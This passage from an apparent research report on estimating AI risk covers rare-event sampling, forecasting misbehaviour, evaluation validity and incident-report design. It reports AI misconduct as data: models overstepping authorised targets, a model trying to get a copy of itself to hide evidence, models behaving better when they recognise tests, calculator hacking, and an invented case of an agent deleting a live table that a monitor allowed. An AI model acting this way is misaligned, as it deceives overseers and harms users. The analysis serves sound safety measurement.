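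Ordinary tests had missed most of the requests that could produce a harmful answer. When the team took one answer to each of 313 harmful requests, the open model Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of them. When the team took 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent.

Small changes in wording also had large effects. For one request about spreading xenophobia, a harmless-looking rewrite raised Llama's probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to more than 1 in 4. Even an accurate probability for one wording is therefore a poor predictor for other wordings, so an analyst needs a sample of how people actually phrase the request. Angell and colleagues used estimates for 30 per cent of their reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the rest, but they split the rewordings at random, so most of the "unseen"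 requests were variants of ones they had already measured. The method also requires access to the model's weights, relies on another model to judge harm, and has so far covered only single replies.

Importance sampling can fail badly if the unsafe version fails in different ways from the original. Reichherzer and colleagues trained models to write more secure code, then reversed the effect of that training and went past the starting point until insecure code became common. From 1,024 answers at that setting, they worked out how quickly failures became rarer as they undid the reversal, and extended the trend back to the trained model.

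Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates, some of which took hundreds of thousands of runs to measure. Among the longer programs, the worst estimates were about 8 times too low and 5 times too high. On one task, importance sampling from the same answers gave about 1 per cent of the true rate, because those answers included none of the original model's insecure programs. The evidence comes from one small model, Qwen3-8B, and short pieces of code.

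In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without using an unsafe version, and put more of the sampling into half-written replies that look likely to end in failure. Analysts also have to decide whether underestimates matter more than overestimates. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared methods on small models for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Some methods returned zero because they never found an input that caused the event. Among the rest, a method that tended to overestimate could score best when underestimates were heavily penalised, while a less biased one often did better when both kinds of error were penalised equally.

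### Checking forecasts against real use

Williams and colleagues provide the most direct test by comparing forecasts with what happened after release. They took real conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, removed its last reply and had the model awaiting release write a new one. An automated grader counted misbehaviour in the new replies and, after the release, in real traffic. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

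Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the later rate. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, which was forecast at 1.7 per 100,000 replies and later occurred at 35.2 per 100,000. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation differed too much from the real system, for example in how its tools behaved. Without that problem, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

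These are good results for behaviour that occurs at least a few times in 100,000 replies. However, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were not made entirely in advance, because the team improved its method after the release, though before looking at the outcomes. The same grader produced both the forecasts and the later rates, so any misbehaviour it cannot recognise is missing from both. The method is also unlikely to catch the rarest failures, since a million simulated conversations have only about a 10 per cent chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) argues that even one-in-a-billion failures matter if a billion people run agents.

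Outsiders can use a less accurate version of this method with public data. When Williams and colleagues started from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they started from recent private data. This suggests that a developer could make outside estimates more accurate by releasing a recent, anonymised sample of conversations.

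### Events missing from every list

Capture-recapture can estimate these events from the overlap between lists. If two lists have n₁ and n₂ entries, and n₁₂ events appear on both, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / n₁₂

In the earlier example, lists of 60 and 40 incidents with 12 in common gave an estimated total of 200, 112 of them on neither list. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains that the formula assumes every event is equally likely to be recorded.

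Copying breaks that assumption. Suppose the editors of the second list add 20 incidents copied from the first. The second list now has 60 entries, 32 of them shared, and the estimated total falls to 60 × 60 / 32, or about 113. The estimated number of missing incidents drops from 112 to 25, although nobody has discovered a new one. The MIT tracker is the extreme case. It takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database, so comparing the two would give an estimate of zero missing incidents.

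For similar reasons, Kumar and colleagues warn that the number of undisclosed events cannot be inferred from duplicates across their registry's overlapping sources. Specialised lists cause the opposite error. If one list covered mainly American incidents and the other mainly European ones, few events would appear on both, and the estimated number of undisclosed events would be too high.

The method is more promising inside a company, where separate systems may record the same agent's actions. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, replayed recorded agent sessions and repeatedly shut down the programs that carried the logs, so that some records disappeared. A hidden ledger kept the true count of actions. Theodoro estimated that count from the surviving logs and the final state of the system, such as changed files and sent messages.

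The 95 per cent range contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had set aside another 23 runs because of problems with their data, and counting them all as failures would lower the success rate from 97 to 90 per cent. Without the final state, the range contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs. The two kinds of log tended to lose the same actions, so the estimate also needed a record with a different origin.

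In simulations, Theodoro found several ways the estimate could be wrong without any sign of it. When the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final state, the range contained the true count only 19 per cent of the time, though it was barely wider than before. When 5 per cent of the entries were duplicates in all three records, the range contained the true count 9 per cent of the time. An auditor would need to check how the company collects and matches its logs before relying on the result.

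## What do evaluation results say about the probability of harm?

An evaluation result measures how often a model fails under one test setup, meaning the prompts, tools, number of attempts, computing budget and safeguards that the testers chose. Statistical methods can give a margin of error for that rate, but the failure rate in real use can differ from it by much more than that margin. A risk model requires the rate in real use, so an analyst who uses the test result has to know how the test setup differs from deployment.

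### From a test to real use

Testers often choose hard tasks because these bring out more failures. Suppose a company tests its agent on ordinary tasks and impossible ones in equal numbers. The agent attempts an unauthorised action in 1 in 20,000 sessions with an ordinary task and 1 in 200 sessions with an impossible one, so the test finds about 1 attempt in 400 sessions. If only 1 per cent of customers' tasks are impossible, the rate in real use is

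0.01 × 1/200 + 0.99 × 1/20,000 ≈ 1/10,000

That is about 25 times lower than the rate in the test. To make this correction, an analyst needs separate results for each type of task and an estimate of the task mix in deployment.

The chance of success also depends on the number of attempts, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt at a task has an independent 2 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. But if the model always solves 2 per cent of tasks and never solves the others, more attempts do not help. The average score is 2 per cent in both cases, so the analyst needs results from repeated attempts at each task to tell them apart.

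Scores also depend on elicitation, which is testers' efforts to get a model's best performance by improving its prompts, adding tools or training it further. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, points out that readers often can't tell why a model scored badly. The model may lack the ability, the testers may have elicited it poorly, or safeguards may have blocked the answers. Companies often test under severe time pressure, and an attacker with several months may get more out of the model than the company's testers did.

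Finally, the probability of harm depends on who uses the model. A skilled chemist may spot an error in a model's answer that a beginner would follow. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) say that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, particularly because a model's capabilities depend on its context, prompts and tools. For the same reason, Jackson and colleagues want risk models to cover the whole AI system, including its tools and interface, not just the foundation model.

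### Capability, tendency and safeguards

Different kinds of evaluation inform different steps of a risk model:

| Test | What it measures | Step it can inform | What the analyst still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Success at a harmful or difficult task when testers try to get the best performance | Chance that an attacker succeeds with the model's help | Number of attackers, and how well they would do without AI |
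| Tendency | How often the model does something harmful that nobody asked for | Frequency of the initiating event | Real task mix, and behaviour outside tests |
| Safeguards | How often refusals, filters or monitors stop a harmful request or action | Branches of the event tree | How attackers respond when a safeguard blocks them |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has results of all three kinds. In a capability test, it scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks from known software flaws. OpenAI ran its cyber tests with access that ordinary users do not get. The result is therefore evidence of what people can do if they have that access or can get round the safeguards, but little evidence of what anyone else can do.

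OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of a model's tendency to go beyond what it is authorised to do when given a difficult or impossible task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. Sol's rate is for very hard tasks without those safeguards, so to estimate how often it would overstep in ordinary use, an analyst would also need to know how often users set such tasks.

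OpenAI concluded that Astra resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions) much better than Sol did. It based this on offline tests and on jailbreak attempts by testers inside and outside the company.

Developers may measure capabilities and safeguard failure rates under different conditions, so multiplying the two results may misestimate the probability of harm. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that it tests safety behaviour at the lowest reasoning setting in its products, because that covers the vast majority of use, and tests capabilities at the highest setting to find the upper limit. Both choices are sensible, but an attacker would probably use the highest setting, where the safeguards may fail at a different rate.

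### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which an AI has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent in the standard one (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

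The gap comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses in detail for the previous version. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it selects. The adapted harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
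|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

An analyst could not convert one column into the other with a fixed correction, because reasoning effort makes a large difference in the standard harness and almost none in the adapted one. The same problem arises with agents. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) compared two programs for running agents on the CORE-Bench Hard benchmark. Switching from one program to the other substantially raised the accuracy of one version of Anthropic's Claude Opus and lowered that of another.

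In July, OpenAI investigated the low scores of its earlier models. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action and the oldest messages once the history grew too long. The score rose to 38.3 per cent when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead. OpenAI recommends that evaluators use these settings because its products use them.

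OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its argument is a good one for estimating misuse. Someone who uses an OpenAI product to attack a company gets the product's memory features, so the adapted harness is closer to what the attacker could do. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and it now reports results from both harnesses.

Some attackers will build a more capable system than the default product. In a third harness, Astra could run code, and it wrote its own maze solvers and planning programs for the games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. An analyst modelling a skilled attacker would need results from a similar setup.

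An ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions an AI takes with the number people need, so even in the right setup it is not a probability of success. People can solve every game, yet OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

### Small samples and related questions

Many tests of dangerous capabilities are short. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes one from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. If a model answered 23 of the 33 questions correctly, its score would be 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 53 to 83 per cent. Testers would need more than 300 questions to narrow the interval to five percentage points either side of that score.

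Related questions contain less information than the same number of separate ones. McCaslin and colleagues' sample text for developers describes a test with 48 questions, each with an average of six laboratory steps to check for errors. That makes 288 steps, but a model that misunderstands an experiment may get several of its steps wrong. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

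effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of steps, m the number of steps per question, and ρ the correlation between results on steps of the same question. If ρ is 0.4, the 288 steps carry as much information as 288 / (1 + 5 × 0.4) = 96 independent ones. For a model that gets 70 per cent right, the margin of error grows from about 5 percentage points to about 9.

Running the same test again does not solve this. A developer could run 33 questions a thousand times and report a very precise score that still depends on which 33 it chose.

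### Saturated, leaked and selected results

A benchmark is saturated when better models can no longer get noticeably higher scores. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent and GPT-6.2 scored 100 per cent in the adapted harness, while in the standard one they scored 62.7 and 70.3 per cent. An analyst with only the adapted results would have seen almost no progress. Saturation is a problem for risk models that infer attackers' success from benchmark scores, because their estimates stop rising when the scores do.

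A test can also stop distinguishing between models while their scores are still well below 100 per cent. OpenAI gave its models o1 and o3 a virology test in which they had to pick one correct answer, and both scored 59 per cent. The test's creator, SecureBio, later required the models to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent while o1 scored 35 per cent. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have been saturated. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at solving problems in virology experiments.

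Scores can be too high if a model has seen the test questions, or discussions of them, during training. OpenAI had this concern about ExploitBench, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. All 20 became public between June and August 2026. Astra took control far more often than Sol and also used two flaws that nobody had reported. These results are good evidence that Astra's ability does not come from memorised answers. The test is less useful for estimating a success rate, because even a perfect score on 20 flaws would be compatible with a true rate as low as 86 per cent.

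Selective reporting also biases results. McCaslin and colleagues cite cases in which companies tested several versions of a model to do well on a particular benchmark, or compared their models with competitors' outdated scores. If a developer tests ten equally good versions, each with a standard error of 3 points, and publishes the best score, that score will be 4.6 points too high on average. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a developer would have a reason to publish the lowest score instead. It could also publish only results with safeguards on, which would make the model look less dangerous than it would be after a successful jailbreak.

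### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of test sessions and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 5 per cent of all other sessions. Testing will find misbehaviour in only 0.5 per cent of sessions, a tenth of the rate in real use. Running more test sessions would make this estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the real rate.

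In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR therefore warned that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

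Astra scored zero on the overstepping test a little over two months later. Better training could explain this result, but so could the model recognising the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as amended six days after publication, cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and refers readers to the findings on test awareness and the limits of monitoring. The zero is still useful evidence, but an analyst should not use it in a risk model as the frequency of overstepping in deployment.

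METR argues that ordinary testing before release cannot settle the question and that evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems. Tests that replay real conversations may also help, since they give a model fewer clues that it is being tested.

### What reporting standards require

Few of these problems are visible in a score alone, so several groups have proposed standards for what developers should publish with it. STREAM is the most detailed on dangerous capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 specialists in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six categories:

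| Category | What a developer should report | Use in a risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | Capability tested, type of attacker and misuse; scores that would show the capability is present or absent; an example question | Links the test to a step in a scenario |
| Test construction and grading (9) | Number and format of questions; quality checks; how people or software graded the answers | Sampling and measurement error |
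| Elicitation (3) | Exact model version; active safeguards; prompts, tools and other techniques | How well the result carries over to deployment |
| Performance (3) | Average or best score; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions | Range for the parameter and its sensitivity to the setup |
| Baseline (5) | Scores of people on the same test and who they were, or another comparison | What AI adds to existing skills |
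| Interpretation (5) | Conclusion about risk; evidence that would overturn it; forecasts; time allowed for review; disagreements | How far to rely on the developer's judgement |

A model report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and one point for meeting the fuller version. For example, the minimum for test size is to state the number of questions. If the developer used only part of a longer test, full credit also requires stating how many questions the original test had and how the developer chose among them. The information has to be in the model report itself, so a reference to somebody else's paper does not count.

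STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could earn a high mark by describing a poor test in full. A high mark is also not evidence that the model is safe. The first version covers only benchmarks, leaving out red-teaming and uplift studies. Uplift studies, which compare people who use AI with people who do not, are better suited to modelling misuse because they directly measure the change in people's performance.

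Every Eval Ever covers far more tests in less depth. Batzner and colleagues designed a standard file format that software can read, along with a public database of results. Each record describes one evaluation run in five blocks:

- who ran the test, and whether they work for the model's developer
- which model they tested, and through which online service or local software
- settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are
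- the scores, how to read them, and their uncertainty
- optionally, the individual questions and answers, including an agent's use of tools

Programs convert the output of three widely used testing tools into this format, so developers who already use one of them do not have to fill in a form. The record marks unknown settings as missing instead of filling in a default. The database can also hold conflicting results, such as the two published scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B model on a general knowledge test, 63.7 and 48.8 per cent. These differ because the testers used different harnesses.

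Individual answers can reveal errors that an average score hides. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 benchmarks on three models and compared the results with published records. On one benchmark, the published answers from the Pythia models were blank and had scored zero, but the rerun produced answers that scored above zero. If the same fault occurred in a test of dangerous capabilities, the zero score would look like evidence that the model was safe.

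*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these schemes, combines that database's records with descriptions of benchmarks and models. The cards show whether a result includes the settings needed to repeat it, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources disagree. They also trace each score to the exact part of the benchmark it came from. For example, a score of 0.994 reported for GPT-5 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced questions in a version called MATH-500. The cards offer a plain-language summary for policymakers and a technical view for researchers.

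Academic studies need similar details. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, proposes that journals reject papers without review unless they state the exact model version, whether the conclusions match the level of model tested, and, where relevant, the reasoning mode. Authors could supply all three in about two sentences.

### How complete are published reports?

Reed and colleagues assessed three model reports from spring 2025 against STREAM's criteria. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts independently assessed most of the tests, and all three authors then settled the disagreements. They also sent their findings to the companies for comment. Some of the criteria are alternatives to each other, so at most 23 applied to any one test.

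For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the minimum for at least one test, and for 8 of those, at least one report earned full credit. No single report came close to meeting 16. Claude Opus 4's report met at least the minimum on 11 of 23 criteria for its best-documented test, and Gemini's on 5 of 19. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Developers could therefore improve their reports a good deal by copying practices that their competitors already follow.

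None of the reports met the other seven criteria, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full, and stating what evidence would show the developer's conclusion to be wrong. Without the elicitation details, an analyst cannot judge how much better a determined attacker might do.

An omission can have a large effect. The Gemini 2.5 Pro report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Readers of the original report could see that the model had improved, but not that it had reached expert level.

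The audit covers only three reports, all written before STREAM existed, and the companies have since released several generations of models. Reed and colleagues also chose companies that were among the most open, so the average developer probably did worse. A more recent review, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), found that public reporting of outside assessments remains inconsistent. Developers' reports often mention outside evaluators without describing their methods, and some analyses suggest that the quality of reporting has declined.

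Reuel and colleagues audited about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, using much simpler criteria than STREAM's. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5 per cent lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Every result for agents lacked the evaluation plan and limits. Where both a developer and an outside party reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while the outside parties' entries included 17 per cent of them on average.

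These figures cover only what reached the database, and a developer may have published some of the missing settings in a document that the software did not read. But an automated risk model would also lack those settings, because it can use only details that a program can find.

Independent checks were also rare, as 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. In 181 groups of results, several organisations had reported the same measure, and in 52 per cent of these groups the results differed by more than the audit's 5 per cent threshold. Reuel and colleagues did not adjust for sampling error, so chance may explain some of the disagreements. Even so, a risk analyst who has only one reported score should allow for more uncertainty than its published margin of error.

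### What a risk model still needs

Full compliance with these standards would make test results much easier to interpret, but several numbers would still be missing. The most basic is how often the tested situation arises in real use. STREAM has no criterion for this frequency, and none of the five blocks in Every Eval Ever covers it. Without it, an analyst could not make the correction shown in the impossible-tasks example.

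Reports also need more detail on safeguards. STREAM requires developers to state which safeguards were active, but not how much effort it takes to defeat them. Since attackers can keep trying, developers could report how often the safeguards fail within 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and for attackers with different levels of skill.

Separate benchmarks also don't measure the correlation between steps. If a model succeeds at half of all break-ins and half of all attempts to avoid detection, the chance of both in the same attack could be anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent. To narrow that range, testers would have to run the steps together and publish the result of each attempt. Every Eval Ever accepts such records but doesn't require them.

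The last gap is in translating a score into a change in risk. STREAM encourages developers to name a score below which a dangerous capability is absent, while Evaluation Cards give no pass mark by design. A risk model requires an estimate of how much more often attackers succeed as the score rises. Uplift studies can provide part of this estimate, although their volunteers may be less skilled or less determined than real attackers.

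### Publishing details without helping attackers

McCaslin and colleagues argue that governments need detailed evidence to avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough. Outside specialists can also find mistakes that a company's own staff have missed. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data on its painkiller Vioxx for five years while patients kept taking it.

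But publishing some details could help attackers. A full biological test might reveal which steps of making a weapon matter most, or describe a little-known pathogen. Publication also creates a statistical problem, since test questions that appear online may end up in the training data of later models.

STREAM deals with both risks by separating the description of a test from its content. Developers can publish one example question with the sensitive parts blacked out. They can give other sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include its statement in their report without losing marks. Jackson and colleagues also favour tiered disclosure, in which some readers see more than others.

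Most of what a risk analyst needs is safe to publish. The number of questions, the margin of error, the number of attempts and the model version give an attacker very little information. Details of elicitation and jailbreaks are harder to publish safely, because a prompt that lets an auditor repeat a result could let an attacker repeat it too. A developer could publish how long its testers worked and how much the score improved, and show the prompts only to the independent body. That body's statement would be most useful to a risk analyst if it included its own estimate of the failure rate, because confirmation that the details exist doesn't give the analyst a number to use in the risk model.

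## What should a standard incident report record, and what can be filled in automatically?

Risk models need records of real events to estimate how often failures happen in ordinary use and how much damage they do. Several groups have proposed standard forms for these records. The forms are fairly good at capturing what happened and what harm it did, but they leave out most of what an analyst needs to calculate a rate. Developers' software already holds much of the missing information.

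### Three proposals

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 fields for the OECD's form, which is designed for use across countries. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, supporting material, the submitter's details, the type of harm, its severity, and how the AI system was related to the incident. The date, the country, and the name and version of the AI system are optional.

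To choose the fields, the team collected 88 candidates from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's own monitor. It kept the 10 that appeared in at least three of the four sources and added 19 that it considered essential. This method favours information that public sources already hold, which may explain why no field records the safeguards running at the time of the incident and none measures exposure directly. The closest is a field with four bands for how widely the system is in use, starting with a pilot project.

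In *AI Incidents*, a proposal from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase (2025) want companies to report near misses as well as incidents, and to report which safeguards were already in place. One of their examples of a near miss is a self-driving car that fails to stop at a stop sign when no other car is at the junction. The OECD classes such events as hazards, along with unsafe conditions that have not led to any event. The two need separate labels because an analyst can count near misses and divide them by exposure, but an unsafe condition has no obvious number of occurrences.

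Despite their names, CSET's "exposed population size" and "frequency" fields do not give a rate of harm, because neither records how many people used the system safely. The first is the number of people the event harmed, and the second is how often those people experience the harm.

Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, proposed combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public, because each channel alone misses events. They also warned that analysts may be unable to combine data collected under inconsistent rules. The chance that an event is reported probably differs between channels, so every report should record which channel it came through.

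*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents an online form for reporting flaws as well as incidents. Following their 2025 work, they define a flaw as a condition or behaviour that allows an AI system to breach a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. Users can send one report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once, in a machine-readable format.

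The three proposals differ most on the fields that matter for estimation:

| Field | Perset and colleagues | Dixon and Frase | Longpre and colleagues | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company involved | Optional | Yes | Part of system details | Accountability |
| Rules or rights breached | Optional | Ethical impact assessment | Optional | Accountability |
| Harm realised | Severity scale separates hazards from incidents | Incident or near miss | Yes-or-no question | Both |
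| Model version | Optional | In attached model documents | Part of system details | Both |
| AI's role | Mandatory | Technical and other causes | Suspected causes | Both |
| Agent's permissions | Level of autonomy only | No separate field | Access an attacker needs | Estimation |
| Safeguards in force | No | Yes | Not listed | Both |
| Detection route | Submitter's link to the event | Reporter's identity | Yes, in security reports | Estimation |
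| Exposure | Four broad bands | No | Prevalence, in words | Estimation |

Using one form for both accountability and learning can cause problems, because a company that expects a fine has a reason not to volunteer a report. Analysts need details of failed safeguards and slow detection, but these are probably the most sensitive because they suggest that the company should have acted sooner. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that few reporting systems served both purposes. They suggest that a government with both goals may need separate systems.

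Even a form with the right fields can produce misleading entries. In the example report that Longpre and colleagues published, a researcher extracts internal parameters from OpenAI's models through its API. The detection method is "testing", but the field for real-world harm is set to true. The description gives results for the models ada and babbage, while the system field contains only GPT-3.5-Turbo. A program that counted harmful events by model would therefore count a researcher's test as harm from GPT-3.5-Turbo and miss ada and babbage.

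### A specimen report

The sample report below describes one of the two harmful events in the earlier agent example, where the monitor blocked 90 of 100 unauthorised attempts across a million sessions. All details are invented.

| Field | Specimen entry | Filled in by | Parameter it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event number | 2026-014, covering one event | Software | Number of events, without duplicates |
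| Date and versions | 3 March; model 4.1, agent program 2.7 | Software | Which sessions count as exposure |
| Task and permissions | Remove test accounts; agent could delete live data without approval | Software | Exposure for this kind of session |
| Initiating event | Agent deleted a live customer table | Software, checked by a person | Attempt rate |
| Safeguards in force | Monitor 3.2 checked the command and allowed it; nightly back-up | Software | Monitor's miss rate; chance of damage |
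| Detection route | Customer complained after 40 minutes | Person | Reporting probability |
| Outcome | Harm realised: nine hours of orders lost, costing $12,000 | Person | Chance of damage and its size |
| AI's role | Agent chose and ran the command; the request was ambiguous | Person | Whether the event belongs in this scenario |
| Exposure period | See usage record for 2026 | Software | Denominator of the rate |

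The last row refers to a separate usage record because nobody can know in March how many sessions the company will run that year. A separate record also covers companies with no incidents to report. Suppose ten companies each run a million sessions, and two of them have one incident each. If only those two report their session counts, the estimated rate is 2 incidents in 2 million sessions, five times the true rate of 2 in 10 million.

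The permissions field helps an analyst apply the harm rate to other deployments. Suppose the usage record shows that the agent could delete live data in only 200,000 of the million sessions, and that both harmful events happened in those sessions. The harm rate in those sessions is 10 per million, compared with 2 per million overall. A company that gives the same agent this permission in every session should use the higher figure if its tasks and safeguards are similar.

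The company can report the 90 blocked attempts as a count in the usage record, broken down by model and monitor version, instead of completing a full form for each. An analyst needs no more detail about them to calculate the monitor's miss rate.

### Short forms and long forms

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting forms from developers, security bodies and incident databases. OpenAI's form for security flaws has 7 fields, while MITRE's form has 53. A longer form gives the recipient more information but takes more effort to complete. Developers told the team that to fix a problem, they need to know the model's version and how the user accessed the model, such as through a website or another company's product. Most forms had a field only for the model's name or left the other details to free text.

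FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in total. Early answers determine which later questions appear, so a person reporting an accident is not asked about attackers. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations on the design. During this consultation, security researchers used early versions to report flaws they had already found. They found some terms ambiguous and wanted an "unknown" option. The team added that option and replaced the phrase "real-world" incident with a question about whether harm had already occurred.

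These sessions improved the form's wording but do not show that people will file more or better reports. Longpre and colleagues leave the effects on reporting rates and on recipients' work to future research.

Optional fields can also bias estimates, because the people who fill them in may not be typical. Suppose 500 people report unauthorised actions by agents, and 100 of them complete an optional field on safeguards. If 80 of those 100 report that a safeguard failed, the share of all 500 events with a failed safeguard could be anywhere from 16 to 96 per cent, because nothing is known about the other 400. It is better to keep the form short and investigate a random sample of reports in detail. If investigators pick 50 of the 500 reports at random and find a failed safeguard in 30, the estimate is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 46 to 72 per cent.

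Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), argue that broad reporting duties for companies could overwhelm the recipient with poor or inconsistent data. They would start with mandatory reports of narrowly defined, severe events and leave lesser harms to voluntary reporting. This would keep the burden low, but near misses would be reported only voluntarily, and the probability of their being reported would be unknown. Automatic counts of blocked actions could supply some of the missing data without giving companies more forms to fill in.

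### Attributing an event to AI

An analyst also has to decide whether the AI system caused the event. Perset and colleagues let a reporter choose one or more of six options for the AI's role: direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, overreliance or intentional misuse, human error, and failure to comply with the law. In one example, which they class as overreliance, a doctor accepts a wrong treatment suggested by a diagnostic tool. A reporter could reasonably call the tool a contributing factor, since its suggestion was wrong.

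How the AI's role is classified can change the results considerably. In the Agent Incident Registry, that role was debatable in 113 of the 487 records. Kumar and colleagues found realised harm in 33 per cent of the events in which an agent acted. Those events include physical systems as well as generative ones. The share could range from 27 to 42 per cent, depending on how they assigned the debatable records.

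Deliberate misuse is even harder to attribute. Suppose police record 50 successful frauds in which criminals used messages written by AI. If 40 would have succeeded with messages the criminals wrote themselves, AI was responsible for only 10 additional frauds, and counting all 50 would overstate its uplift by a factor of five. No incident form can show what would have happened without AI, so the analyst needs an uplift study or a comparison with similar criminals who did not use it.

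A form can record facts that help with attribution, such as who or what chose, approved and carried out the action, and whether anyone had a chance to stop it. Analysts can then apply their own rule for what counts as caused by AI, and change it later without asking for new reports. For significant events, Dixon and Frase recommend an independent investigation agency, because important causes may not be apparent when a company files its report.

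### What developers' software can fill in

Dixon and Frase recommended in 2024 that policymakers explore collecting technical and contextual data automatically. An agent's software can log the model version, the available tools, the permissions, each command and the monitor's decision while the agent runs. A person who fills in a form a week later may not know any of these, and the company may have changed the settings by then.

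FLARE-AI has an optional field for a session identifier, which the developer can use to find the session's log. A user could therefore complete the six required fields and leave the technical details to the developer. This works only if the developer keeps its logs long enough. It also gives the developer control over evidence of its own failures, but an outside auditor could reduce that problem by comparing some completed reports with the original logs.

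Software can fill in only part of an incident report. It can record that an agent deleted a table, but not that a shop lost a day's orders as a result. It may also be unable to tell whether the user wanted the deletion, especially if the user asked for it in a meeting or an earlier email.

Staff also have to search for the attempts that the monitor missed. In the agent example, a random search would find one per 100,000 sessions on average. If all the missed attempts involve deleting data, and only 20,000 of the million sessions contain a deletion, staff could search just those and find one per 2,000. If they read only a random tenth of the 20,000, they have to record that fraction, because each missed attempt they find then represents ten.

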